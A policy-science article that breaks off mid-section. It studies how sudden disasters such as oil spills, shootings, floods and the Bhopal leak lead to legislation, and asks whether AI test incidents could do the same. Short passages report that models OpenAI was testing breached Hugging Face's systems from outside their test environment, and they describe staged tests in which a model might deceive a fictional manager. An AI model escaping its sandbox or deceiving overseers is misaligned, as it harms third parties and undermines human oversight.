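# When dramatic AI test incidents become focusing events for legislation

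## What is a focusing event, and how can one lead to a law?

A focusing event is a sudden, rare event that is harmful or suggests that greater harm is possible, and that the public and policymakers learn of at nearly the same time. Oil spills, plane crashes and explosions at chemical plants are the usual examples. Political scientists use the idea to explain why a legislature can leave a problem alone for a decade and then pass a law on it within a year or two. They also want to explain why many shocking events lead to no law.

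Misbehaviour by an AI model during testing is a new candidate for a focusing event, and the public mostly hears about it from the company that built the model. Whether such incidents can lead to laws is no longer a hypothetical question, because models that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The relevant theory is about forty years old and was developed with oil, aircraft and natural disasters in mind.

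### Three streams and a window

The term goes back to John Kingdon, a political scientist who interviewed people working on US health and transport policy and published *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* in 1984. Kingdon studied the agenda, the list of subjects officials are paying serious attention to at a given time. This list is always far shorter than the list of problems. He explained which subjects reach the agenda using three "streams", so named because each runs largely independently of the others.

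The problem stream contains the conditions that people think government should address. Officials notice these through indicators such as the crime rate, through feedback on existing programmes, or through a focusing event. Important conditions don't always get attention, and people disagree about what the problem is. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) give the example of tobacco, which over five decades has been seen as a source of jobs and tax revenue, a harmful but legal product, something to regulate, and part of an "epidemic". The policy stream contains proposals, which academics, agency analysts, congressional staff and lobby groups write and argue over, mostly out of public view. The politics stream contains election results, the balance between the parties, pressure from interest groups, and what politicians believe the national mood is.

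A law becomes possible when a problem has officials' attention, somebody has a proposal ready and the politics are favourable. Kingdon called this short period a policy window. Later researchers split it in two, as Signé (2026) explains in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*. Advocates join a problem to a proposal in the "agenda window", then have to find the votes in the "decision window", where they face vetoes and the limits set by how many seats each party holds. A disaster can easily open the agenda window without opening the decision window.

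Kingdon argued that a solution is often older than the problem it gets attached to. He was building on the "garbage can" model of organisations, published by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen in 1972, which describes solutions as "looking for issues to which they might be an answer". In practice, the looking is done by people Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, such as a lobbyist, senator or professor who has spent years on a proposal and who, when something goes wrong, argues that the proposal would have prevented it. They need to have the proposal ready because writing a workable bill can take longer than the policy window stays open.

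The USA Patriot Act is a clear example of a law that followed a focusing event. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, observes that many if not most of the Act's provisions had been on the political right's wish list for years before the attacks of September 11, 2001. The commission that investigated the attacks reported in 2004, well after Congress had passed the Act. So a law can follow an event very quickly, before anyone has worked out what caused it.

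### What counts as a focusing event

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, to cover crises and disasters, symbols that catch on (such as the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine), and even a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland's 1997 book *After Disaster* limited the term to crises and disasters and defined it in a way researchers could test. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, quotes and applies that definition.

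Under this definition, a focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It happens at a moment people can identify, so its discovery comes as a shock, unlike a gradual rise in a statistic. Air travel is safer than road travel, but an air crash is far more dramatic than the same number of deaths spread over thousands of road accidents, because it kills many people in one place at one time.

A focusing event does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, so a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, can qualify. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 did no visible damage and by all accounts killed no one, yet it drew enormous attention. When an event has no victims, though, its meaning is easier to dispute. Birkland recounts how the nuclear industry presented the accident as a success, arguing that the plant's layers of backup systems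 had worked.

The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area, such as a stretch of coast, or on a "community of interest", such as the patients who take a particular drug. Finally, policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. If officials had known for months, they could have dealt with the matter quietly or prepared their defence.

Birkland calls these events *potential* focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will attract. The qualifier also keeps the theory from being circular. If researchers used the term only for events that had led to laws, the claim that focusing events lead to laws would be true by definition. In his work, Birkland looked for effects over the two years after an event.

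DeLeo and colleagues find that the COVID-19 pandemic was not a focusing event on the classic definition, despite its effect on Congress and the press, because it was not sudden, did not surprise experts, and was not confined to one area. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* treats the same pandemic as a prime example of one. The narrower definition seems more useful because it allows for problems to reach the agenda in other ways. But the boundary is not sharp, since DeLeo and colleagues concede that when indicators pile up quickly, as case counts did in the 2014 Ebola epidemic, they affect officials much as a single shock does.

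Birkland has also grown more doubtful of his original assumption that a disaster makes its own causes clearer and so narrows the debate. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, people blamed guns, video games, music, lax parenting and school budgets. Congress settled on harsher penalties and money for school security, a choice that depended at least as much on its powers as on what people thought had caused the shooting, since it cannot easily censor entertainment and does not run schools.

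### Sudden change and fading attention

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones start from a different observation, which they call punctuated equilibrium: most policies hardly change from year to year, but occasionally one changes enormously. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, trace this pattern to limits on attention. Congress and the president can handle only a few subjects at a time, so they leave the rest to small communities of specialists. Where a single interest dominates such a community, it has a "policy monopoly", which depends on a favourable public image. Civilian nuclear power had one while people associated it with progress and expertise. When opponents linked it with danger, outsiders got involved and the monopoly began to collapse. At such times small causes can have large effects, because press coverage, public concern and hearings reinforce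 one another. All three rose together over crime in the late 1960s. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. A disaster can set off a burst like this, but so can an accumulation of minor events. It is also easy to credit the wrong event. Baumgartner and Jones date the collapse of the old nuclear regime to 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, which many people believe finished off the American nuclear industry.

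In 1972 Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem rises and fades. At first the problem exists but the public pays it little attention. Then comes "alarmed discovery", with a burst of enthusiasm for solving it. As people begin to realise what real progress would require, their interest declines, and the problem passes into a "post-problem" state. Downs based this on his impressions of environmental politics. Peters and Hogwood tested it in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. They admit that this is a rough proxy for policy, but almost every policy area did have a clear peak decade. Across five areas, including defence, welfare and transport, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. Because agencies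 outlast the alarm that created them, timing matters greatly to both sides. Advocates try to get a law through during the alarm, and opponents try to delay it until people are weighing what it would require.

### From draft to statute

In the United States anyone can draft a bill, but only a member of Congress can introduce one. Introducing a bill requires little of the member, and the bill receives a number that begins with H.R. in the House or S. in the Senate. It then goes to one or more committees, and most bills get no further. A committee that takes up a bill may hold hearings, amend the text in a session called a markup, and vote to report the bill to the full chamber for a vote.

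The other chamber must then pass the same text. If the two have passed different versions, a conference committee with members from both can write a compromise, and each chamber then votes on it. The president signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Bills that are not enacted by the end of a two-year Congress lapse, and their sponsors have to start over. Most state legislatures follow a similar process, with the governor signing or vetoing the bill.

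Attention from lawmakers, the introduction of a bill and its enactment are three different outcomes, and claims that an event "led to action" often fail to distinguish them. A hearing shows that a committee is interested, and a new bill shows that at least one member has a proposal. Only enactment can change what people are legally obliged to do, and even a new law may change little. DeLeo and colleagues note that many laws passed after disasters only send more money to existing programmes.

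### The Exxon Valdez and the Oil Pollution Act

On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled almost 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. Just under seventeen months later, President George H.W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. According to *30 Years Ago*, a timeline from NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, Representative Walter B. Jones had introduced the bill, H.R. 1465, on March 16, eight days before the spill, so the law was not simply a response to it.

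It was far from his first attempt. Jones (1989), in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation*, wearily recounted fourteen years of trying. The core idea had barely changed. Whoever spilled the oil would pay for the damage up to a limit, and a fund financed by the oil industry would cover the rest.

| Congress | What became of the comprehensive oil-spill bill |
|---|---|
| 94th (1975–76) | Jones's committee reported it; a second committee took no action |
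| 95th (1977–78) | The House passed it 322–59; the Senate passed a different version ten days before the session ended, too late for a conference |
| 96th (1979–80) | The House passed it 288–11; negotiators dropped it from the Superfund law on hazardous waste |
| 97th (1981–82) | The Reagan administration opposed it; it never reached the floor |
| 98th (1983–84) | The House passed it as part of another bill; the Senate did not act |
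| 99th (1985–86) | Both chambers passed versions; talks failed in the last minutes of the session |
| 100th (1987–88) | The House passed it inside a budget bill; negotiators dropped it |
| 101st (1989–90) | Enacted |

The Amoco Cadiz spilled 68 million gallons off Brittany in 1978, about six times as much as the Exxon Valdez, and the Ixtoc I well in Mexico's Bay of Campeche spilled at least 125 million in 1979 and 1980. Neither spill led Congress to pass the bill, perhaps because both happened off foreign coasts. In 1980 the toxic waste at Love Canal, in New York State, hurt the bill by drawing Congress's attention to hazardous waste, and the oil provisions were left out of the resulting law. Earlier spills had led to a narrower change. After the Torrey Canyon wreck off Britain in 1967 and the Santa Barbara blowout of 1969, Congress made spillers liable for cleanup costs for the first time.

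Hardly anyone opposed the basic idea, as the House votes show. The main obstacle was preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Most of the House bills would have replaced at least some state liability laws or cleanup funds with a single national system. The Senate's 1986 bill would not have displaced any state law, and neither chamber would compromise.

In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream had been full since the mid-1970s. The politics had also improved, as the Reagan administration had dropped its opposition in 1984 and Congress had passed a tax for the fund, on condition that a liability law followed by a deadline. The problem stream changed in March 1989 with the Alaska spill. Birkland attributes the spill's effect to its setting and its pictures, because television almost immediately showed oiled birds and sea mammals in what Americans thought of as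 pristine wilderness. On June 23 and 24, 1989, three more vessels spilled oil in Rhode Island, Delaware and Texas. Moorman and Stone, in *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, attribute the unanimity of the final votes to public concern over these three spills and the one in Alaska.

Even so, the bill nearly stalled again. The Senate passed its version in August 1989, and the House passed its own in November by 375 to 5, but the conference to reconcile them lasted into the summer. In June 1990 The Texas Observer (1990) blamed the delay on two provisions, a double-hull requirement that oil interests opposed and a preemption clause that they wanted. That same month the tanker Mega Borg burned off Galveston and released 5.1 million gallons of oil. Crow (1990), in *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers*, suggested that the latest accidents might prompt lawmakers to act. In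 early August both chambers approved the final text with no votes against.

The states won the argument over preemption, and section 1018 of the *Oil Pollution Act of 1990* leaves them free to impose additional liability. Bush's signing statement, which the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1990) reproduces, also lists a billion-dollar fund, new standards for building and crewing ships, and higher penalties. In it, Bush also objected to an unrelated provision, a moratorium on oil and gas exploration off North Carolina, Jones's home state.

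The spill plausibly made another failure too embarrassing for either chamber to risk. It did not cause the proposal or its passage in the House, which Jones had managed in five earlier Congresses. DeLeo and colleagues credit the spill with breaking the deadlock, and the record supports them. The main rival explanation is the tax deadline at the end of 1990, but an earlier deadline had passed in 1987 with no law, and Congress had simply set a new one.

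### The vocabulary of AI testing

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The term has no fixed technical meaning, so each law sets its own threshold. Developers and outside groups run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Some have right and wrong answers, like exams. In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries to find a system's flaws, for instance by trying to talk a model into helping with a crime. When developers release a model, they report its capabilities, test results and safeguards in a document called a system card.

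Current models can also run code, browse the web and send messages, so testing them is riskier than grading written answers. Testers therefore often run them in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep them away from outside systems.

A test incident is any reported misbehaviour by a model during an evaluation, and there are two quite different kinds. In a staged test, researchers build a scenario to see whether the model misbehaves. They might invent a company, with staff and e-mails, and give the model a chance to deceive its fictional manager. Nothing the model does there harms anyone outside the test. In a test breach, such as the one that affected Hugging Face, the model acts on real systems outside the test, whose owners never agreed to take part.

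## How often do vivid events lead to new laws?

People remember the Exxon Valdez spill partly because a law followed it, so judging from such cases would overstate how often focusing events lead to laws. A fair estimate has to include the storms, spills and shootings after which legislators did nothing, and researchers have compiled several samples that do this since the 1990s. In one of the best, on US mass shootings, the shootings clearly increase the number of bills. The evidence that they increase the number of laws is much weaker, and some of the laws that pass do the opposite of what gun-control campaigners wanted.

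### Four kinds of disaster

Birkland's *After Disaster* compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why some disasters change the agenda and others hardly affect it. He studied attention to the problem, not legislation. His model, which lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise, used five factors: media coverage, damage and deaths, the scope of the disaster, how many people mobilised to discuss it, and the tone of what they said about existing policy.

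The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes because there is more political activity around earthquakes. Congressional testimony shows the difference. At hurricane hearings, witnesses talked mainly about disaster relief, whether or not they had a particular storm in mind. Witnesses at earthquake hearings also talked mainly about relief when discussing a particular earthquake, but otherwise they talked mainly about the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, a federal research programme that Congress created in 1977.

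That programme gave engineers and earth scientists something specific to defend and expand. Congress didn't create a comparable programme for windstorms until 2004, when it copied the earthquake model and attached the new programme to the renewal of the old one. A hurricane can wreck a coastline without anyone bringing Congress a proposal to reduce the damage from the next one. By contrast, oil and nuclear companies have a policy to defend, and environmental groups are eager to attack it. Birkland returned to the role of organised groups in a 1998 article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*.

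Four kinds of disaster are a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides how well organised the experts are. But the comparison shows that a disaster's size is a poor guide to what people in Congress will talk about afterwards.

### Laws without learning

Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) asks whether governments learn from vivid events. The book covers aviation security, the September 11 attacks, earthquakes and hurricanes. For natural disasters, the main lesson experts wanted governments to learn was mitigation, which means acting in advance to reduce damage, such as by tightening building codes or limiting building in floodplains.

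Congress passed many disaster laws from 1950 onwards, most of which paid for relief. The best time to mitigate, or reduce damage from future disasters, is during rebuilding, but that is when residents and local officials are busiest getting back to normal. In 1988 the Stafford Act allowed the federal government to add mitigation grants worth 10 percent of what it spent on repairing public facilities. After the Midwest floods of 1993, Congress raised the share to 15 percent of federal relief. States could still get the money only after a disaster. From 1988 to mid-1996, spending on these grants was less than 2 percent of spending on general disaster relief.

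In 2000, Congress finally created a programme for mitigation before disasters, but gave it little money. By then the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had been running a similar scheme, Project Impact, for three years. When an earthquake struck near Olympia, Washington, in 2001, Seattle suffered relatively little damage, and supporters credited the project. The Bush administration ended it that year, and members of Congress tried and failed to restore $25 million for it. Birkland suggests that the project was easy to end because FEMA had started it without a mandate from Congress and few local champions fought for it. It is also hard to build a campaign around a disaster that did little damage.

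Birkland concluded that mitigation had become law without changing how officials behaved. Politicians gain more from fast, generous relief than from spending the same money on prevention. Counting each law as a success can therefore overstate the effect of disasters, even when the count includes every disaster.

### Mass shootings and state gun laws

The most careful study of events and legislation is *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019). It covers 20,409 firearm bills introduced in the fifty state legislatures from 1990 to 2014, of which 3,199, or about 16 percent, became law. The researchers also listed mass shootings, which they defined as incidents unrelated to gangs or other crime in which someone shot and killed at least four people, at least three of whom were not the shooter's relatives or partners.

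Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares how legislation changed in states that had a shooting with how it changed in other states over the same period. This accounts for national trends and permanent differences between states, but it works only if the timing of shootings is close to random. The three economists checked 32 economic, demographic and policy variables and found that only unemployment predicted shootings. Higher unemployment was associated with fewer gun bills, so it would have led them to underestimate the effect of shootings.

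A mass shooting increased the number of firearm bills introduced in the state where it happened by about 15 percent in the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Mass shootings accounted for only 0.13 percent of gun deaths. By a rough estimate, one death in a mass shooting had as much effect on the number of bills as about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides.

Across all states, the number of enacted gun laws rose by 9 percent after a shooting, but this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions more than doubled. In the year after the shooting at Santa Fe High School, for example, Texas expanded a programme that trains teachers to carry weapons. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on laws that tighten restrictions or on the number of laws that Democratic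 legislatures passed.

Some shootings may still lead to gun control. Shootings that killed ten or more people led to more tightening under both parties, but only eleven cases support that finding. California enacted several gun laws after the 2015 San Bernardino shooting, according to The Conversation's *Gun control fails quickly in Congress after each mass shooting*. To classify the laws, the economists paid pairs of people to read summaries without knowing the state or year. The two readers agreed only 52 percent of the time, so the results on loosening and tightening rest on 37 percent of the laws.

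The study also can't detect a national response, because its method removes anything that affects every state at once. After the Uvalde school shooting in May 2022, Poliquin said Congress rarely acts because Republican senators who voted for gun control would be out of step with the voters they need. A month later Congress passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, a fairly modest gun law. His explanation still seems right for most shootings, but the average response to past shootings is not much help in predicting the response to the next one.

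The shootings gave everyone in a state legislature a reason to talk about guns, and the party in control decided what to do about them. Republicans had their own theory of how to prevent the next shooting, and in many states they had the votes to pass laws based on it. So attention to a problem can help either side, including the one that campaigners assume the event has discredited.

### What the Olympics reveal about news coverage

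Luca and colleagues also found that an extra hour of television coverage after a shooting was associated with 13 percent more gun bills. This doesn't show that coverage caused the bills, since deadlier shootings get more coverage and might prompt more bills anyway. Officials can also create coverage by briefing reporters about a problem they already plan to address.

Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, separated the effect of coverage from the severity of a disaster by using other news, which changes how much coverage a disaster gets but has nothing to do with how bad it is. In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. On the same day a student shot and wounded six classmates near Atlanta, a month after Columbine. American networks covered the shooting but not the storm, whose victims received no US government relief. About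 a year earlier, on a quieter news day, the networks had covered an Indian storm of similar size, and the US ambassador declared it a disaster two days later, which released aid.

Two storms are too few to show a pattern, so the economists assembled data on 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. The US disaster-assistance office responded to 19 percent of them, and the evening news covered about 10 percent. The economists measured competing news by whether the Olympic Games were on and by "news pressure", the number of minutes that broadcasts gave to their top three stories, averaged over the forty days after the disaster. On the night of the O.J. Simpson verdict, the top three stories took up sixteen and a half minutes of a half-hour programme.

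During the Olympics, a disaster was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. An extra 2.4 minutes of news pressure lowered the chance of coverage by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3. If competing news affects relief only by pushing the disaster off the air, we can divide the drop in relief by the drop in coverage (3/4) to estimate that coverage would raise the chance of relief by about 75 percentage points. The full estimates are close to 70 points, with a wide margin of error.

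This large figure applies only to disasters that get on television if little else is happening. Whatever else was on television, the United States would have sent relief after the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake and none after many small disasters. Across all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg put the average effect at no more than about 16 points.

The causal claim holds only if competing news affects relief solely by reducing coverage of the disaster. But a huge story might also distract officials, and some Olympics were diplomatic crises. The economists therefore removed the politically charged Summer Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984, and the link between the Olympics and relief was just as strong. Separately, they dropped the third of each year's disasters that had the most competing news. The effect remained among the rest, and it's hard to see why a slow month for television news would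 in itself make an ambassador more generous. The numbers of people killed and affected were also unrelated to either measure of competing news.

The study is convincing evidence that news coverage changes what governments do, but the decision it examined was a very easy one. A single ambassador could declare a disaster, and until 2002 the declaration allowed the mission to spend up to $25,000. A law needs majorities in two chambers, and legislators often can't begin work on it until the next session, after the news coverage has ended.

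Coverage also favours some kinds of harm. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a drought has to kill 40,000 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcano that kills one. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar bias in 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries. Earthquakes, accidents and wildfires got more attention abroad than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures, and coverage rose strongly with the number of deaths. The absence of deaths therefore puts an AI test incident at a disadvantage in getting coverage, however much it worries specialists.

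### The events that led to nothing

Much of the older research consists of case studies, and researchers tend to choose events that were followed by a law because there is more to write about. But a researcher who studies only those events can't tell how often events lead to laws, or which features of an event made the difference, because the forgotten events may have had the same features. Even when a law did follow an event, it might have passed at about the same time without it.

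*Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?* (Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold, 2024) covers all thirteen major floods in Switzerland between 1848 and 2020, which partly avoids the bias of studying only events that changed policy. It identifies the floods using hydrological records, damage and geographical reach, then traces whether each contributed to a fundamental change in flood policy. The floods of 1868, 1987 and 2005 did. The other ten led at most to minor revisions or reinforced changes already under way.

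The three floods were also the costliest, with damage of roughly 1.4, 1.3 and 2.8 billion Swiss francs. Deaths mattered less. The 1910 flood killed 27 people and led to small adjustments, while the 1987 flood killed eight and contributed to a new hydraulic engineering law. Damage and policy change matched closely, but the political scientists had to judge for themselves which floods had caused change, and an expensive flood is easier to credit with change. They also used a strict standard, under which a flood that led to a useful but limited law would count as a failure.

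In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) examined the same question in 85 countries. Under a UN agreement, governments graded their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk. The researchers tested whether grades improved more between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 in countries whose disasters in the earlier period had been more frequent or more severe than their own long-term average. These countries did not improve more and, if anything, improved slightly less.

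Japan's disaster losses in that period, which included the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, were 3.4 times its thirty-year average, but the grade it gave itself did not change. Chile's losses were 5.5 times its average, and it reported the second-largest improvement of any country. Self-awarded grades are weak evidence, and these missed some real reforms. Japan, for example, replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012, after the Fukushima accident. Averages over several years also can't isolate the effect of a single shocking event. Even so, Nohrstedt and colleagues undermine the idea that governments will reform once disasters are numerous or severe enough.

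### What turns attention into a law

Birkland lists four conditions for policy change after a disaster: media attention, an issue that matters to much of the public, advocacy groups, and existing policy ideas. Later research supports the last two better than the first. Of the three Swiss floods that changed policy, only the 2005 flood attracted unusual attention from newspapers or parliament. After the 1868 flood, the government rather than parliament pushed for change. Attention may matter less in Switzerland because the cantons and federal specialists handle most flood policy, so the country is a poor model for a fight in the US Congress.

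But all three floods helped people who already wanted a change in policy. Before 1868 the Swiss Forestry Association had argued for years that cutting down forests made floods worse, and officials had ignored it. By 1987 environmental groups had spent decades campaigning for rivers to have more space, against opposition from farmers, landowners and municipalities. After 2005 four federal agencies pushed for the integrated approach they had set out in a 2001 guideline. American gun-control groups were much weaker than their opponents for most of the period Luca and colleagues studied. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected this to change, with better-informed advocates ready to promote specific policies each time the issue makes the news.

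A ready proposal still needs votes to pass. The gun study is most useful on this point because it covers the same kind of event under legislatures with different majorities. The evidence on organised groups is weaker, because researchers cannot assign lobbyists to disasters at random and groups may organise where they already expect to win.

A vivid event is also more likely to lead to a new law if no recent law has already met the demand. The Swiss flood of 1876 hit half the cantons and did more than 800 million francs of damage, but new flood legislation was already under way, and politicians saw little need for more. Even a successful coalition may need years to pass a law. Switzerland passed its hydraulic engineering law in 1991, four years after the flood that helped it pass, and the law that followed the 1868 flood took nine years. In the US Congress, where unfinished bills lapse every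 two years, a coalition that needed four years would have to reintroduce its bill at least once.

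## What laws followed chemical disasters, and did they fit the cause?

A law can follow a disaster within months and still do little about what went wrong. A law fits the disaster if it would have covered, prevented or limited the event that lawmakers used to justify it, which is a separate question from whether it passed. Chemical disasters are useful for judging fit because the immediate cause is often simple, such as a leaking tank or buried dump. But the most influential part of the law that Congress passed after the gas leak at Bhopal deals with pollution that factories release on purpose.

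### Two leaks at Union Carbide plants

On December 3, 1984, a tank at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas. Wolf (1996), in *Fear and Loathing about the Public Right to Know*, reports more than 2,500 deaths and over 200,000 injuries. Later estimates of the deaths are much higher. Wolf writes that the company had not seriously considered how to prevent an emergency and was unprepared to respond to one.

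Foreign disasters don't always lead Congress to act, as the oil spills off Brittany and Mexico had shown. But Union Carbide was an American company, and in August 1985 its plant in Institute, West Virginia, released aldicarb oxime, another chemical used to make pesticides. More than 150 people needed medical attention. Company officials had not told local authorities about the release because they didn't believe the gas would leave the site. As at Bhopal, local officials were unsure what had escaped and how to protect people. The Institute leak was far smaller than Bhopal, but after it, it was harder to argue that such accidents happened only in poor countries. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that toxic releases in the United States had killed 135 people and injured nearly 1,500 in the previous five years.

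### A right-to-know law, by one vote

The idea of making companies disclose their chemicals predated both leaks. Russell (1988), in *Your Right To Know What You Breathe And Drink*, traces it to a 1970s campaign for workers' right to know what they were exposed to on the job. Campaigners then demanded the same right for people living near factories. Many states and towns passed such laws before Congress did, and by 1988 some 30 states had them. Congress was already renewing Superfund, the 1980 toxic waste cleanup law, so supporters could add their right-to-know bill to the renewal.

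A handful of people proposed disclosing routine pollution, as opposed to accidents. *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) describes how David Sarokin and Warren Muir, working with the research group INFORM, explained to congressional staff how little the public knew about toxic pollution. Ronald Outen, a Senate committee aide, helped turn the idea into legislative language. The EPA and most environmental groups took little interest, because disclosure seemed weak compared with legal limits on pollution.

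The House Superfund bill already covered about 400 extremely toxic chemicals. Bob Edgar and Gerry Sikorski proposed an amendment to add routine emissions that could cause long-term harm to people. John Dingell, a fellow Democrat, warned that it would cover even the neighbourhood hairdresser, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The House: Superfund Financing*. The amendment passed by 212 votes to 211 on December 10, 1985. In *Superfund*, the League of Conservation Voters (LCV), a campaign group, presented the vote as a response to Bhopal.

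Graham and Miller call the disclosure requirement "last-minute, little-noticed". That description is hard to reconcile with the one-vote margin, or with Wolf's recollection of a heated debate in which industry and the Reagan administration's EPA opposed the right-to-know provisions. With a margin that small, anything that changed one member's vote, including Bhopal, could have been decisive.

Some evidence suggests that disasters don't usually win House members over, though. In *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, Kahn (2007) compared fifteen House votes that came soon after one of five disasters with representatives' votes on other environmental measures. On average, members were less likely to take the environmental side on the measures tied to a disaster. Liberals from the Northeast were the most likely to shift toward the environmental side. But sponsors may propose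 more demanding measures after a disaster, which would lower support even if the disaster had made members more sympathetic. Only one of the fifteen votes concerned Bhopal. A disaster might still matter by bringing a proposal to a vote that it would never otherwise have had.

The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act became law on October 17, 1986, as part of the Superfund renewal. This was just over 22 months after Bhopal and about 14 months after Institute.

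### What the Act required

The emergency half of the Act fits the two leaks fairly well. Each state had to set up a commission, which appointed local committees to write plans for chemical accidents. Companies had to tell these bodies and the fire department which hazardous chemicals they stored, and immediately report any sizeable release beyond the site boundary. The reporting rule would have made the company's silence at Institute illegal, although officials who wrongly believed the gas would stay on the site might have made the same mistake again.

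The Act did much less to prevent leaks. It relied on plans and information, but authorised no federal money for the planning. In 1988 an EPA official told Russell that only about half of the local committees would finish their plans on time. Congress did not require accident-prevention programmes at chemical plants until it amended the Clean Air Act in 1990. Serious accidents remain common. Gross (2026) reports in *Chemical Accidents Are on the Rise as Trump Proposes Weakening Regulations* that industrial accident releases that hurt or killed people have increased by nearly 50 percent in recent years.

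Section 313, the part that became famous, has little to do with accidents. It created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the toxic chemicals that factories release in normal operation. Most of these releases are deliberate and legal. Under the original rules, a manufacturing plant had to report if it had at least ten full-time employees and made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year (lowered from 75,000 over two years), or otherwise used more than 10,000 pounds. The initial list of about 320 chemicals combined lists that New Jersey and Maryland had drawn up for their own purposes.

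For each chemical, the plant fills in a standard form showing how much it released into the air, water and soil, and how much it sent elsewhere as waste. Plants can estimate these amounts instead of measuring them. The forms are due by July 1 of the following year, and the EPA publishes the results in a database that anyone can use to compare plants. Section 313 does not require plants to reduce their releases.

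The EPA expected 30,000 facilities to file the first reports in 1988, but by late September about 17,200 had done so. Even so, the reported totals far exceeded earlier estimates. In 1985 Representative Henry Waxman had estimated that companies released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and he later recalled that industry "went haywire" over the figure. The inventory initially showed 2.7 billion pounds of air releases, although this included some chemicals that the EPA later removed from the list.

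Publishing the figures put pressure on companies mainly through rankings. According to Graham and Miller, executives who acted on the figures wanted above all to be off the list of top polluters by the next edition. In 1998 the campaign group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website where people could enter a zip code to see the largest polluters in their county. The head of the chemical industry's trade association promptly warned members that they would have to make further cuts.

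### How much of the fall was real?

Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases from manufacturers fell by 46 percent, counting only chemicals that stayed on the list throughout. Releases dropped by 37 percent in the first five years, 10 percent in the next five and 4 percent in the final year.

Some reductions existed only on paper. A plant might count an activity as recycling one year and later reclassify it as "in-process recovery", which it did not have to report. Natan and Miller (1998), in *Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?*, surveyed facilities by telephone and found that half of the reductions in waste between 1991 and 1994 were paper changes. This finding does not justify halving the 46 percent, because the survey covered all toxic waste, of which manufacturers released only about a tenth into the environment. Paper changes could also raise the totals. In 1994 a new estimating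 method increased some pulp and paper mills' reported methanol emissions as much as tenfold.

Even real reductions may have had causes other than disclosure. Three pulp and paper mills accounted for 40 percent of the national fall in releases to surface water. One had closed, another was producing less because of weak demand, and the third had installed pollution controls under a settlement with the EPA. Releases to the air fell by 61 percent, but the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act had introduced new controls on toxic emissions. The effects of disclosure and regulation are hard to separate because the inventory's first totals had strengthened the case for those amendments. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, complained that the EPA had declared the programme a success without properly evaluating its effects.

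A fall in pounds released may not mean an equal fall in danger, because the inventory doesn't adjust for toxicity or for how many people a chemical reaches. A company could also improve its figures by switching to an equally harmful unlisted chemical. Somewhat reassuringly, releases of known or suspected carcinogens fell by 16 percent between 1995 and 1999, compared with 7 percent for all listed chemicals.

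Pollution from the reporting plants probably fell, but by less than the headline figure, and disclosure was probably one of several causes. EPA (2025) reported a fall of 54 percent over 25 years, but that figure can't be combined with the earlier one because metal mines and power stations only started reporting for 1998. Borst (2025), in *EPA: Chemical pollution climbed in first years of Biden's term*, reports that the total rose from 3.05 billion pounds in 2021 to 3.35 billion in 2023, though the 2023 total was still 21 percent lower than a decade earlier.

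### Thalidomide and a bill about prices

The 1962 US drug amendments passed much faster, because Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years on a bill and needed a reason for Congress to take it up. Kefauver chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, which opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959. The main complaint was high drug prices. The Federal Trade Commission had investigated antibiotic prices the year before. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) describes drug prices as a growing source of economic stress for Americans.

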